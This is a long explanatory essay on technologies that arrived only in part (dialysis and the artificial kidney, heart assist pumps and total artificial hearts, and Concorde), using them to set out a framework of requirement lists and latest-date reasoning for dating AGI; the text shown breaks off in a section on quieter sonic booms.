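# Long-awaited technologies that arrived only in part, and what they imply for dating AGI

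## What does it mean for a technical goal to arrive in part?

Engineers and physicians have pursued some goals for decades under one short name, such as "artificial heart", "supersonic air travel" or "quantum computer". Working versions of all three have been built and used, but none has become what its early proponents described. Surgeons routinely implant pumps that assist the heart, but a permanent artificial heart is still not an ordinary treatment. The airliner Concorde carried passengers faster than sound on a few routes and then retired. Quantum computers have beaten ordinary computers on narrow tasks. Anyone who wants to say when such a technology arrived, or when it will, first has to decide what would count as arrival.

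The goal of building an artificial heart combines several conditions, although the name makes it sound like a single thing that either exists or does not. The device should pump enough blood for both sides of the heart, fit in the chest, run for years without breaking or causing clots, and use a power supply that a person can live with. It should also be cheap and plentiful enough for most of the people who need one. These conditions are the *requirement list*, and the aim as its proponents first stated it, with all its conditions, is the *full goal*. Engineers can meet one condition decades before another. Invention & Technology's *The Inner Limits*, a history of artificial organs, describes the original aim as a whole organ that surgeons could implant and that would let the patient live a normal life. When a whole organ seemed out of reach, researchers made partial organs, or "assist devices",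 that copied at least one of its functions.

### Weak forms and partial substitutes

In a *weak-form arrival*, the intended kind of device exists but meets only some of the requirements. A *partial substitute* is a different kind of device that serves much of the same need. A temporary artificial heart is a weak form because it replaces both pumping chambers, but only while the patient waits for a donor. An assist pump is a partial substitute because it helps the failing heart instead of replacing it, so even a much better pump would not be an artificial heart.

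This distinction matters for dating AGI because a weak form can grow into the full goal by meeting more of the list, while progress on a substitute may not meet any more of it. Whether something counts as a weak form or a substitute depends on how the proponents worded their aim. Someone who only wanted people with failing hearts to live longer could fairly call the assist pump a weak form of that goal.

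A goal can shrink in several ways, often more than one at a time:

- The device performs part of the function.
- It works for hours or weeks where the need lasts for years.
- It reaches a small group of users, because it is scarce or expensive or suits few of them.
- It works as a demonstration, which proves the thing possible and helps nobody yet.
- It works only with outside support, such as trained staff, supplies or a fixed installation.

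The history of the artificial kidney contains all five.

### The artificial kidney

A person normally has two kidneys, which work around the clock. Each is about the size of a fist and has about a million filtering units. *Your Kidneys & How They Work*, a guide from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK), divides a unit's work into two steps. First, a cluster of tiny blood vessels lets water, wastes and other small molecules out of the blood but holds back cells and proteins. A tubule then returns almost all of the water to the blood, along with the minerals and nutrients the body needs, and the rest becomes urine. The kidneys filter about 150 quarts (roughly 140 litres) a day, of which only one or two quarts leave the body. They also remove acid and keep salts and minerals in balance. According to NIDDK's *The Role of Your Kidneys*, they make hormones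 that help to produce red blood cells, control blood pressure and keep bones healthy.

Haemodialysis does some of a kidney's work. A machine pumps the patient's blood through a filter, the dialyser, made of very thin hollow fibres. A prepared solution flows along the outside of the fibres in the opposite direction, wastes cross into it, and the cleaned blood returns to the arm. NIDDK's *Hemodialysis* notes that people sometimes call the dialyser an "artificial kidney". The usual schedule is three sessions a week of about four hours each, so the machine works for about 12 of the week's 168 hours, or 7%. Fluid builds up between sessions, so patients have to limit what they drink, and many feel exhausted for hours after a session. Treatment at home can be longer or more frequent, which brings it closer to what kidneys do, but most dialysis centres require a trained partner in the house, and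 the training takes three to eight weeks.

Even while it runs, a dialysis machine has nothing that does the work of the kidney's tubules or its hormone-producing tissue. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Research Progress and Critical Challenges of Bioartificial Kidneys in Renal Replacement Therapy*, make the same point about wearable and implantable filters, which remove wastes but cannot reproduce the kidney's reabsorption, metabolism or hormones. Drugs fill part of the gap. The Lasker Foundation, which awards prizes for medical research, gives the example of erythropoietin, a kidney hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Doctors now give patients a manufactured version for anaemia. Survival is still poor. Chen and colleagues report that about 42% of dialysis patients in the United States and 33% in China survive five years, though diabetes and high blood pressure, which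 cause much kidney failure, would probably shorten many of these lives anyway.

A transplanted human kidney covers far more of the list. *The Future of Dialysis and Kidney Xenotransplantation* (Zoccali, Mallamaci and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the more complete replacement, with better long-term results. The paper is unlikely to be biased against dialysis, since one co-author works for the dialysis company Fresenius Medical Care. But a donor's kidney is a substitute for the artificial kidney that was the goal, and a partial one because donors are scarce. Chen and colleagues give a rate of about 4 transplants for every 100 dialysis patients in 2024.

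Newspapers announced the arrival of an "Artificial Kidney" in 1913, after John Abel, a pharmacologist at Johns Hopkins University, passed the blood of living animals through porous tubes in a bath of salt solution. Abel objected to the term, according to *Between two stools*, a study of pharmacologists' Nobel nominations.

The German physician Georg Haas performed dialysis on a person in 1924. According to *Dr. Willem Kolff* (Sharma, Khav et al., 2024), the session lasted 15 minutes because Haas wanted only to show that the procedure was safe. It is a very clear example of a demonstration without practical use.

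Willem Kolff, a doctor in the occupied Netherlands, built a much larger machine in 1943. He wound about 40 metres of cellophane sausage casing around a drum, which turned in a bath of salt solution while the patient's blood ran through the casing. Fifteen of his first sixteen patients died, and nobody could tell whether the machine had helped the survivor. On 11 September 1945, a woman in a coma woke after eleven and a half hours of treatment. Her own kidneys recovered and she lived for years.

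Kolff's drum was still a narrow success. *Artificial Kidney Engineering*, a review of dialysis membranes, points out that it removed toxins but not excess fluid. It therefore could not treat patients whose failing kidneys had left fluid in their lungs. It also helped only in acute failure, where the kidneys may recover. Each session damaged an artery and a vein, and after a few sessions doctors had nowhere left to connect the machine.

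By Kolff's own standard, however, this may have been all or nearly all of the goal. After watching a young man die of kidney failure in 1938, he set out to build something that would clean the blood of acutely ill patients until their own kidneys recovered. The stricter list above is based on what a natural kidney does. People can therefore disagree about which proponents and which statement should count under "the aim as its proponents first stated it."

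For people whose kidneys never recover, dialysis arrived in 1960, when Belding Scribner and his colleagues in Seattle fitted a machinist named Clyde Shields with a U-shaped Teflon tube. The tube joined an artery to a vein and stayed in place between sessions, so staff could connect him to the machine repeatedly. Shields lived for 11 more years, and another early patient for 36. Reiser (1995), in *History of Medical Technology*, writes in neighbouring sentences that Kolff created the artificial kidney in 1944 and that Scribner introduced it as "a clinically usable machine" in the early 1960s, and does not treat the dates as conflicting.

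At first, very few people could get dialysis. Scribner's centre had room for only a fraction of the applicants, and a committee that included lay people chose among them. That changed in the United States from 1973, when Medicare, the public health insurance programme, began to pay for the treatment. *The Grand Challenge of Nephrology* calls this the first time that replacing an organ's function became routinely available.

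Freedom from the fixed machine is harder to date. Invention & Technology credits the University of Utah with a "Wearable Artificial Kidney" in the mid-1970s that left patients nearly as mobile as an implant would have. Yet *The evolving field of nephrology*, a report from the scientific advisory board of the European Renal Association, still describes a continuously working wearable kidney as an aspiration. Zoccali and colleagues describe a small trial in which five of seven participants completed 24 hours on a wearable device before the researchers stopped the trial because of technical problems, including a build-up of carbon dioxide in the circuit.

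The labels add to the confusion. In January 2026, patients in Utrecht began testing a machine named NeoKidney. UMC Utrecht's *Patients test a portable artificial kidney at home for the first time* uses the word "portable". NL Times' *New kidney machine could free patients from lifelong hospital care* (2026) refers to a portable dialysis machine in one sentence and to "the first wearable artificial kidney" in the next. Portable and wearable are different requirements, and specialists distinguish between them. *Transportable, portable, wearable and (partially) implantable haemodialysis systems* (Wieringa, Bolhuis and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate word for each stage.

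Implanted artificial kidneys are still being tested in animals. Chen and colleagues report that an implanted filter cleared wastes from the blood of sheep for 72 hours. The filter does not perform a kidney's metabolic and hormonal functions, so researchers want to place living kidney cells behind such a filter. In one trial of a device with living cells, used outside the body, 33% of the acutely ill patients treated with it died within 28 days, compared with 61% of those on conventional treatment. But researchers stopped a later trial when an interim analysis suggested that it would not show a benefit. Karin Gerritsen, a kidney specialist at UMC Utrecht, regards the cell-based kidney as a link between current dialysis and the final aim of fully restoring or replacing a failing kidney, according to ICT&health's *Biokunstnier moet dialyse dichter bij werking van echte nier brengen*, a Dutch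 report on a new programme to build one.

### The latest-date rule

The arithmetic behind all these dates is simple. Number the requirements from 1 to n, and let T_i be the date at which engineers meet requirement i. The full goal arrives at the latest of these dates:

T_full = max(T_1, T_2, …, T_n)

A weak form corresponds to a chosen subset S of the requirements, and it arrives at the latest date within that subset:

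T_S = max of T_i, for i in S

Because every requirement in S is also on the full list, T_S can never be later than T_full. It can easily be decades earlier.

If S contains only "removes enough waste to save a patient", the artificial kidney arrived in 1945. If S also includes "for years on end", it arrived in 1960, and if "for Americans in general" is added, it arrived in 1973. If S includes producing the kidney's hormones, or being a lasting implant, it has not arrived yet. Each answer is correct for its own S, so two historians who disagree about 1945 and 1960 may agree on every fact about Kolff's drum. Further research into the drum would not settle their disagreement.

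Most requirements are matters of degree, so applying the rule means choosing thresholds. For duration, a threshold of 15 minutes gives a very different T_i from one of 11 years. A single device also has to meet all the requirements at once. A machine that keeps people alive for years in a clinic and a filter that runs for three days inside a sheep do not amount to a durable implant. If the individual dates come from different devices, their maximum is only the earliest date at which the full goal could have arrived.

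For a goal that has not yet been reached, each requirement has a probability of being met by a given year. The full goal can be no more likely to arrive by then than its least likely requirement, and it will usually be less likely. Suppose a goal has five requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met by 2040. If the five are independent, the chance of meeting them all is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. If a single breakthrough would deliver all five, the chance stays at 80%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how closely the requirements are linked, which is often unknown. It depends about as much on how the goal is defined. With independent requirements, a forecaster who drops two of the five from the definition raises the estimate from 33% to 51% without learning anything new about the technology.

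Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, though exact definitions differ. The question of whether it has partly arrived comes up because AI systems already in wide use do some of this work well and some of it badly.

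## Why do heart assist pumps outnumber total artificial hearts?

The US National Institutes of Health started an artificial heart programme in 1964 to develop a machine that would replace the failing heart, support the patient permanently and run on an implantable power source. No device in use today does all of this. The pump that surgeons usually implant leaves the failing heart in place and gets its power from a cable that passes through the skin, although some people have lived with one for more than a decade.

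In heart failure, the heart can no longer pump enough blood for the body. The condition affects 6.7 million adults in the United States and accounts for more than 450,000 deaths a year, according to Bagley's article for the American College of Surgeons, *With “Real Momentum,” Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter* (2026). Surgeons there transplanted roughly 4,500 donor hearts in 2024, so most people who need a new heart have to rely on drugs or a machine.

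### How an assist pump works

The heart is two pumps that beat together. The right side pushes blood from the body through the lungs, and the left side takes it from the lungs and pushes it around everything else. A *left ventricular assist device* (LVAD) helps only the left side. Rose, Gelijns and colleagues (2001), in *Long-Term Use of a Left Ventricular Assist Device for End-Stage Heart Failure*, describe a model that works like this:

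1. Blood returns from the lungs to the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.
2. It flows out through a tube in the tip of the ventricle and into a mechanical pumping chamber in the patient's abdomen.
3. The mechanical chamber pushes it through a second tube into the aorta, the body's main artery. Valves on either side of the chamber keep the blood moving in one direction.
4. A line through the skin, the *driveline*, connects the pump to a controller on the patient's belt and to batteries in a shoulder holster.

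Surgeons attach newer pumps directly to the tip of the heart, but the blood takes the same route.

Doctors use these pumps as a *bridge to transplant*, supporting the patient until a donor heart becomes available, or as *destination therapy*, supporting the patient for the rest of their life. In *From innovation to implementation*, Alhuneafat, Obeidat and colleagues (2026) add *bridge to recovery*, where the patient's own heart improves enough to work without the pump.

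The heart can recover only if it is left in place, and leaving it there also makes the engineering much easier. The patient's own right ventricle still pushes blood through the lungs, so the device needs only one pump, with one inlet and one outlet. If the pump breaks, the left ventricle can often keep some blood moving, perhaps for long enough to get the patient into surgery. In Rose and colleagues' trial, seven patients died because their pumps failed, but surgeons replaced the pump in ten, which would hardly have been possible if every failure had killed immediately.

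### What a total replacement has to do

A total artificial heart gives up that reserve. The surgeon cuts out both ventricles, and the machine has to drive both circulations.

The two sides of a total artificial heart must move the same amount of blood. If the right pump moves 5.1 litres a minute and the left one 5.0, an extra litre collects in the lungs in ten minutes. Experiments in Houston suggest that balancing the two pumps is less of a problem than engineers long thought. Over about eight and a half years, the surgeon William Cohn and his colleagues replaced the hearts of 68 large animals with pairs of rotary pumps. According to Bagley, many of the animals stayed stable without constant adjustment, because each pump moved more blood when the pressure at its inlet rose, even at an unchanged speed. Small clots from the veins caused more trouble, because they lodged in the narrow gaps of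 the right-hand pump and could stop it abruptly.

Only 30 of the 68 animals lived longer than a week, so the experiments cannot show much about balance over months or years. Cohn, the source for much of Bagley's article, also has a stake in the answer because he is chief medical officer of BiVACOR, which is developing a total artificial heart.

The machine also has to fit in the chest. BiVACOR expects its device to suit people with a body surface area above 1.4 square metres, which it says includes most men and women, though this would exclude small children. The machine must also run without stopping. A heart that beats 100 times a minute beats 144,000 times a day and more than 50 million times a year, and a mechanical copy has to withstand the same number of beats.

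### From beating pumps to spinning ones

Early designers of assist pumps and of total artificial hearts copied the heartbeat. They used plates or bursts of air to squeeze a flexible chamber, and valves to keep the blood moving forward. The parts that bent or rubbed wore out. Rose and colleagues found ruptured linings, worn bearings, failed motors and faulty inlet valves in the pumps they tested.

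A rotary pump moves blood in a continuous stream rather than in beats, using a small bladed wheel, the impeller, that spins inside a housing. It therefore needs no valves or flexible chamber. In an *axial-flow* pump, such as the HeartMate II, blood travels along the impeller's axis, as water passes a propeller in a pipe. In a *centrifugal* pump, such as the newer HeartMate 3, blood enters near the centre and the impeller throws it outwards. Magnets suspend the HeartMate 3's rotor, so it has no bearings to wear out. The wide channels around the rotor reduce damage to blood cells and leave fewer places where blood can stand still and clot.

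The change brought a new problem, because blood vessels normally receive blood in pulses. Dugal, Malhi and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Mechanical Circulatory Support (MCS)*, link continuous flow to bleeding in the gut. One suspected cause is mechanical stress on the blood, which damages a protein needed for clotting. The HeartMate 3, a newer pump, varies its rotor speed to produce a slight pulse. Bleeding is still common with this pump, so Dugal and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the pulse overcame the problem.

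### REMATCH and MOMENTUM 3

The first good evidence that an assist pump could work as a long-term treatment came from REMATCH, a trial by Rose and colleagues. Between 1998 and 2001, they enrolled 129 people at 20 transplant centres who had end-stage heart failure but could not have a transplant, most often because of their age. They randomly assigned 68 to a pulsing HeartMate pump and 61 to the best available drug treatment.

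After one year, 52% of the pump group and 25% of the drug group were alive. After two years the figures were 23% and 8%. The two-year difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and by then the researchers were following only five patients with pumps and three without.

Patients with pumps also spent a median of 340 days out of hospital, compared with 106 for patients treated with drugs. At one year, 15 of the 23 pump patients who answered a questionnaire could climb a flight of stairs without difficulty. None of the six drug patients who answered could, and three other drug patients were too ill to answer.

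The pump was still dangerous. Serious complications were 2.35 times as frequent as in the drug group. Of the 41 deaths among pump patients, 17 were from sepsis and seven from failure of the device. No pump system failed completely in the first year, but the chance of failure by the end of the second was 35%. The manufacturer, Thoratec, helped to fund the trial and employed one of its authors, and patients and doctors inevitably knew who had a pump. These are reasons for some caution about the questionnaires, but they matter less for the count of deaths.

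MOMENTUM 3 was a much larger trial, but it compared two rotary pumps, so it cannot show how long the same patients would have lived on drugs. Mehra, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Five-Year Outcomes in Patients With Fully Magnetically Levitated vs Axial-Flow Left Ventricular...*, followed 1,020 patients from 69 US centres. Of these, 515 had received the HeartMate 3 and 505 the HeartMate II, chosen at random. About 61% received the pump as destination therapy.

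Survival did not differ significantly at two years, but by five years it was 58.4% with the HeartMate 3 and 43.7% with the HeartMate II. Among destination-therapy patients, it was 54.8% and 39.4%. Most of the improvement came from fewer blood-related complications. With the HeartMate 3, pump clots fell from 0.108 to 0.010 per patient per year, strokes from 0.136 to 0.050, and serious bleeding from 0.765 to 0.430. Patients still had a serious bleed about once every two and a third years on average.

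The later results have gaps. The trial was originally meant to end after two years, so the researchers had to set up a separate study to continue it. Of the 536 patients still on a pump at two years, 59 supplied no further data and only 295 enrolled fully in the extension. For the others, Mehra and colleagues had to assume that nobody had a disabling stroke after the second year. The survival advantage is more secure, because they calculate that it would disappear only if HeartMate 3 patients who dropped out had died at three or more times the rate of those who stayed.

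Of the 515 patients with a HeartMate 3, 141, or 27%, were still on the pump after five years, 156 had died, and another 156 had received a donor heart. The five-year survival of 58.4% is not the share still on a pump, because the calculation follows people who receive a transplant only until the day of the operation. Around one in six of the destination-therapy patients, who were supposed to keep the pump for life, eventually had a transplant.

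### Three total artificial hearts

The SynCardia heart is the only total artificial heart approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and its 2004 approval covers only use as a bridge to transplant. It descends from the Jarvik-7 of the 1980s and replaces both ventricles and all four valves. Two hoses through the chest wall supply it with compressed air. Early patients had to stay connected to a massive console, but some patients can now go home with a portable driver. Bagley cites a ten-year study in which 79% of patients with the device survived to transplant, compared with 46% of a control group. But Dugal and colleagues cite a study in which 70% of patients with the device had major infections and 23% had strokes.

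Support with the SynCardia heart usually lasts for months, but some patients have lived with it for years. In March, Picard Medical (2026), the parent company of its maker, reported that a 29-year-old who received the device in September 2021 lived with it for 1,636 days, almost four and a half years, before a transplant in February 2026. At 100 beats a minute, that would be about 236 million beats. The company also mentions a patient who passed eight years. A manufacturer has every reason to publicise its longest survivors, so these cases are weak evidence of what a typical patient can expect, but they do weaken the argument that a beating machine must wear out quickly.

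The French company Carmat took a different approach with its Aeson heart, in which a hydraulic system produces the beat, sensors adjust the rate to the body's needs, and treated cattle tissue covers the surfaces that touch the blood. Carmat ultimately aimed to get Aeson approved for permanent use. When Dugal and colleagues reviewed the field in mid-2025, Aeson was approved in Europe as a bridge to transplant but was still under study and unapproved in the United States.

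BiVACOR abandoned the beating design. Its heart, invented by the Australian engineer Daniel Timms, has one moving part, a disc with blades on both faces that magnets hold in place without contact. One face sends blood to the lungs and the other sends it to the body. Clots had caused trouble in the animal experiments, so the designers left enough room on the right-hand side for small ones to pass. The disc can also change speed once a second to give the patient a pulse. Levitated rotors had already worked in assist pumps, and BiVACOR extended the same basic idea to both sides of the heart.

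The first patient, a 58-year-old man in Houston, received the device on 9 July 2024 and lived with it for eight days until he received a donor heart. According to BiVACOR's *News Releases*, all five patients in the first US study survived to transplant. That is encouraging, but the study tested only short-term support, since the patients stayed in intensive care and quickly went back on the transplant list. A patient in Sydney received the device on 22 November 2024, went home with it, and lived with it for more than 100 days before a transplant.

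Two later Australian patients died of bleeding inside the skull several weeks after the operation. Bagley reports that an independent review pointed to the management of blood pressure and blood-thinning drugs rather than to the device. That distinction is useful to engineers but matters less for deciding whether the technology has arrived, because managing those drugs is part of living with the device. The FDA agreed in late 2024 to let 15 more patients join the US study, but as of March 2026 their operations had not yet taken place. In May 2025 it also granted the device "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review but is not an approval.

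### Who gets which device

US surgeons implant about 3,000 LVADs a year, according to Alhuneafat and colleagues, and virtually all new ones are HeartMate 3 pumps. Surgeons worldwide have implanted a little over 2,100 SynCardia total artificial hearts since the 1980s, according to SynCardia's parent company. At the current rate, US surgeons implant more LVADs than that in less than nine months.

| Device | What it replaces | How it moves blood | Approved use | Implants |
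|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartMate 3 (LVAD) | Nothing; it assists the left ventricle | Levitated rotor | Bridge to transplant or destination therapy | Nearly all of about 3,000 US LVADs a year |
| SynCardia | Both ventricles and four valves | Compressed air, beating | Bridge to transplant | More than 2,100 in total |
| Carmat Aeson | Both ventricles and their valves | Hydraulic, beating | Bridge to transplant, in Europe | 122 in total |
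| BiVACOR | Both ventricles and their valves | Levitated rotor | None; in early trials | At least 8 by March 2026 |

Heart assist pumps outnumber total artificial hearts partly because many patients do not need a total replacement. If only the left side of the heart has failed, an LVAD is enough and requires a less drastic operation. *Left Ventricular Assist Device as a Destination Therapy*, a review of long-term use, reports that 29,143 patients received an approved long-term device from 2012 to 2021. Rotary LVADs made up 93.7% of these devices, and all other types, including total artificial hearts, made up the remaining 6.3%.

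Approval for permanent use also matters. A patient on a bridge device eventually needs a donor heart, so the supply of donor hearts limits how many people such a device can save. Permanent use, known as destination therapy, has no such limit and now accounts for most LVAD implants in the United States. Bridge to transplant has fallen below 15% of implants since the rules for allocating donor hearts changed in 2018. But the donor limit cannot be the main reason SynCardia's numbers are so low, because its total over four decades is less than half the number of hearts US surgeons transplanted in 2024.

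LVADs are common only in comparison with total artificial hearts. After REMATCH, Columbia Magazine's *New Hope for Heart Failure Patients* (2002) suggested that the pumps could extend the lives of as many as 100,000 people a year. The current US figure is about 3% of that. Elsewhere the pumps are much rarer. In India, which has more than 1.4 billion people, surgeons had implanted 128 in total by March 2023. Alhuneafat and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of money, trained staff and follow-up care, which a better pump alone would not supply. Even this successful substitute is still far from meeting the requirement that an artificial heart be cheap and plentiful.

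### Failure on both sides

An LVAD depends on the right ventricle, which often fails. Dugal and colleagues put the share of LVAD patients who develop right heart failure at up to 40%. Karaca, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Durable Mechanical Circulatory Support with HeartMate 3*, followed 215 patients at a Turkish hospital and found that about a quarter had right heart failure soon after the operation. Among those aged 65 or over, the share was nearly half, although that group had only 21 people. The study excluded 12 patients who had needed pumps on both sides from the start, so the true share of people with the problem was somewhat higher.

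Better LVADs have not solved the problem of right heart failure. In the MOMENTUM 3 trial, it was about as frequent with the HeartMate 3 as with the older pump, and deaths from heart failure were also similar. The new design reduced clots, strokes and bleeding caused by the pump, but it could do little for the right side of the heart, which an LVAD does not support.

Surgeons can implant a second pump on the right, but no rotary pump has US approval for long-term use there, so surgeons adapt pumps made for the left side. Results vary widely. Dugal and colleagues cite one small study of paired HeartMate 3 pumps in which 91% of patients were alive after 18 months, and another in which about 54% were. With so few patients, the difference could come from surgical technique, how ill the patients were, or chance. People whose hearts fail on both sides would benefit most from a total artificial heart,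 and they are the clearest case of *residual demand*, the need that a partial substitute leaves unmet.

### The cable through the skin

Every LVAD now in ordinary use needs a driveline, and bacteria can follow it into the body. In REMATCH, the chance of a device infection within three months was 28%. At the Turkish hospital, 45 of the 215 patients (20.9%) had a driveline infection over a median of 603 days on the pump. The two studies measured different things over different periods, so they do not show how much the problem has shrunk. In MOMENTUM 3, a fairer comparison, the rate of major infection was similar with both pumps. Mehra and colleagues also list disconnected power cables among the less common causes of death, so some patients' own hearts could not keep them alive without the pump.

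The obvious remedy is to send electricity through the skin, from a coil outside the body to a coil inside it. This is easier if the pump needs little power. BiVACOR's heart uses roughly one watt for each litre of blood it moves per minute, or about five watts for a person at rest, and the company hopes to eliminate the driveline in a later version. Eliminating it would remove a major source of infection, but the patient would still have to wear and recharge a battery, whereas the 1964 aim was to put the power source inside the body.

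### How long is permanent?

Whether any of these devices counts as permanent depends on how long it must last. The usual standard is a transplanted heart, and about half of the people who receive one die within ten years. At the Turkish hospital, the patient with the longest support had lived with a HeartMate 3 for 3,617 days, just under ten years. Five-year survival there was 63.8%, close to the figure in MOMENTUM 3. An LVAD can therefore last as long as many transplants do, even if the average patient does less well with one.

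The evidence for total artificial hearts is much thinner. A few patients lived for years with SynCardia's device, but it has no US approval for permanent use. Cohn says of BiVACOR's rotor that "there's no reason it shouldn't last indefinitely", since it touches nothing and so doesn't wear down. He may be right, but a patient also depends on the electronics, the power supply and years of treatment to prevent clots without causing bleeding. The longest reported test of all of these together in a person is the Sydney patient's, which lasted somewhat more than 100 days.

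## What did Concorde achieve, and why did supersonic travel stay rare?

In the 1960s, governments and airlines expected supersonic aircraft to become the usual way to cross oceans. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, and the United States started work on a larger supersonic airliner the following year. A 1967 study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, even if they had to stay below the speed of sound over land. Boeing designed its 747 so that it could become a freighter once supersonic aircraft had taken its passengers.

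Concorde was fast, but it met few of the other requirements for a common way to cross oceans: fares that ordinary long-distance travellers will pay, enough range for the main routes, noise that people on the ground will tolerate, and hundreds of aircraft.

### What arrived in 1976

Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. It had about 100 seats and cruised at Mach 2.02, just over twice the speed of sound. In 1977 it flew from New York to London in just under three and a half hours, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core, but AI gets the first ride* (2026). The same trip now takes about seven hours. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 also carried passengers faster than sound, making 55 passenger flights in 1977 and 1978, although National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly)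 Coming Back* (2026) describes Concorde as the only passenger jet to do so.

Airlines had reserved more than 70 Concordes by the late 1960s, but Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973 and most other airlines followed. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, six of them for development and testing. The other 14 went to British Airways and Air France and had about 1,400 seats in total, roughly as many as four 747s, though each Concorde could make more crossings in a day.

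Concorde's lasting routes ran from London and Paris to New York, with flights to Washington for part of the period. A ticket cost more than ordinary first class, and by the end a return trip between London and New York was listed at around $12,000. Concorde was therefore a weak-form arrival. It was a true supersonic airliner in regular service, but it mainly served one ocean crossing and a small number of rich or well-funded travellers.

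### How a sonic boom forms

An aircraft pushes air aside as it flies, and the disturbance spreads outwards at the speed of sound. Below that speed, the pressure waves run ahead of the aircraft. Above it, the aircraft outruns its own waves, which pile up into a cone of compressed air trailing behind. The angle μ between the edge of the cone and the flight path depends on the Mach number M:

sin μ = 1/M

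At Mach 2 the angle is 30 degrees. People on the ground hear the boom when the edge of the cone sweeps over them. The aircraft drags this cone along for the whole supersonic part of the route, so the boom is heard all along it, not only where the aircraft "breaks the sound barrier". From Concorde's cruising height, the boom covered a strip roughly 80 km wide.

The rise in pressure from the sonic boom was small, about 2 pounds per square foot, or 0.1 per cent of normal air pressure. But it came so suddenly that it sounded like an explosion and could rattle windows. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by sending military jets over Oklahoma City to make about eight booms a day for six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

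In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over US land. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, attributes the ban to opinion surveys in which people objected to the noise. Other countries had similar restrictions. Concorde's service from London to Singapore stopped in 1977 after three return trips because Malaysia objected to the noise. It resumed in 1979 on a different path, but India also refused to allow supersonic flight over its territory, and the airlines ended the service in 1980. The American airline Braniff flew Concorde between Washington and Dallas for about a year, but just below the speed of sound, so passengers paid a high fare for a flight that was hardly any faster.

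These bans ruled out nearly every route across a continent. They don't fully explain the failure, because the FAA's forecast of 500 aircraft already assumed supersonic flight only over water. The North Atlantic stayed open, but only two airlines bought Concorde, both owned by the governments that had funded it.

### Fuel, range and a fleet of fourteen

Shock waves also create drag, which the engines must burn fuel to overcome. At cruising speed, Concorde produced about seven units of lift for each unit of drag, while a 747 at its slower cruising speed produced about 17. Concorde's tanks held around 95 tonnes of fuel, and a flight from London to New York used most of it, or at least three-quarters of a tonne per seat. An early 747 burned a broadly similar total on the same trip but carried three or four times as many people. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, just before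 Concorde entered service, which raised costs most for aircraft that burned the most fuel per passenger.

High fuel consumption also limited Concorde's range. It could fly about 7,000 km, enough for the 5,500 km between London and New York but not for the 8,800 km between Los Angeles and Tokyo. Passengers had the most hours to gain on Pacific crossings, but stopping to refuel would have used up much of the time saved.

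Development cost the two governments more than £1 billion at the prices of the time. That is more than £70 million for each of the 14 airliners, compared with about £5 million each if there had been 200. The governments wrote off most of this cost, so the airlines never had to recover it through fares. By most accounts, British Airways covered Concorde's running costs for much of the 1980s and 1990s, but an airline that also had to pay the full price of the aircraft could not have covered its costs.

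It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. Vezess' *A NASA különleges felvételt osztott meg egy kísérleti gépről* (2026), a Hungarian article, attributes the rarity of supersonic travel to cost, fuel, noise and regulation together. This is reasonable because they reinforced each other. Fewer routes led to fewer orders, which raised the cost of each aircraft and spare part. Fuel was probably the hardest of the four to escape, because lifting every ban would have added routes but would not have reduced the fuel cost of flying a seat across the Atlantic.

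### What travellers used instead

Most people who wanted to cross an ocean took a wide-body jet, which was a partial substitute for supersonic travel. Many more people could afford the fare, but the jets did not offer supersonic speed. The 747 entered service in 1970, six years before Concorde. Airlines bought hundreds of wide-bodies and cancelled their Concorde orders.

Better beds on slower flights may later have drawn passengers away from Concorde, but this is conjecture. British Airways introduced flat beds in business class in 2000, and a traveller who can sleep through the night has less reason to pay for a shorter flight. Madsen Pirie, who flew on Concorde five times, recalls in the Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again* that it drew its passengers from first and business class. He gives no figures, and it is hard to separate the effect of better beds from that of the crash and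 the weak economy of the same years.

Remote meetings came too late to explain Concorde's failure to spread. Skype, which made internet calls popular, appeared in August 2003, two months before British Airways' last Concorde passenger flight. Video calls may well have reduced demand for a successor since then, but supporters of supersonic travel can reply that people would still benefit from making their remaining business trips faster.

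### An arrival that was reversed

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris and killed 113 people. The other Concordes stayed on the ground until November 2001, and returned to a market that had shrunk after the attacks of 11 September. Air France and British Airways withdrew the aircraft in 2003, citing low demand and rising maintenance costs, and no airline has offered supersonic passenger service since.

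The latest-date rule assumes that a requirement stays met once engineers have met it. Concorde is a counterexample. If E_i is the date at which requirement i lapses, the goal is in place at time t only when

T_i ≤ t < E_i, for every i

Suppose quiet supersonic flight over land becomes legal and practical in 2027. Airlines first met the other requirement, carrying paying passengers faster than sound, in 1976, so the later of the two dates is 2027. But nobody will be able to buy a ticket for such a flight in 2027, because supersonic passenger service ended in 2003 and an airline would have to start it again.

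Concorde's withdrawal ended the production of parts, the training of crews and the support of a certified engine, although the knowledge of how to build such an aircraft survived and several Concordes are in museums. Rolls-Royce and a French company that is now part of Safran built Concorde's engines. The American company Boom Supersonic later sought an engine for a new supersonic airliner. Rolls-Royce worked with Boom from 2020 but left in 2022, and Safran was not interested, New Atlas reports. Boom now has to develop its own engine.

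Concorde was also unusually easy to give up, because its passengers could take a slower aircraft the next day, whereas dialysis patients have no such ready substitute.

### Quieter booms and the rules over land

Supersonic flight over land could become acceptable if aircraft either kept their sonic booms from reaching the ground or made them quieter.

The first is *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, so its speed is about 340 metres per second near the ground and 295 at cruising height. Shock waves bend upwards as they descend into warmer air, and if the aircraft is slow enough, they turn back before reaching the ground. For this to happen in still air, the aircraft must fly slower than the speed of sound at the ground, which limits it to about 340/295, or Mach 1.15. The limit varies from day to day with wind and temperature.

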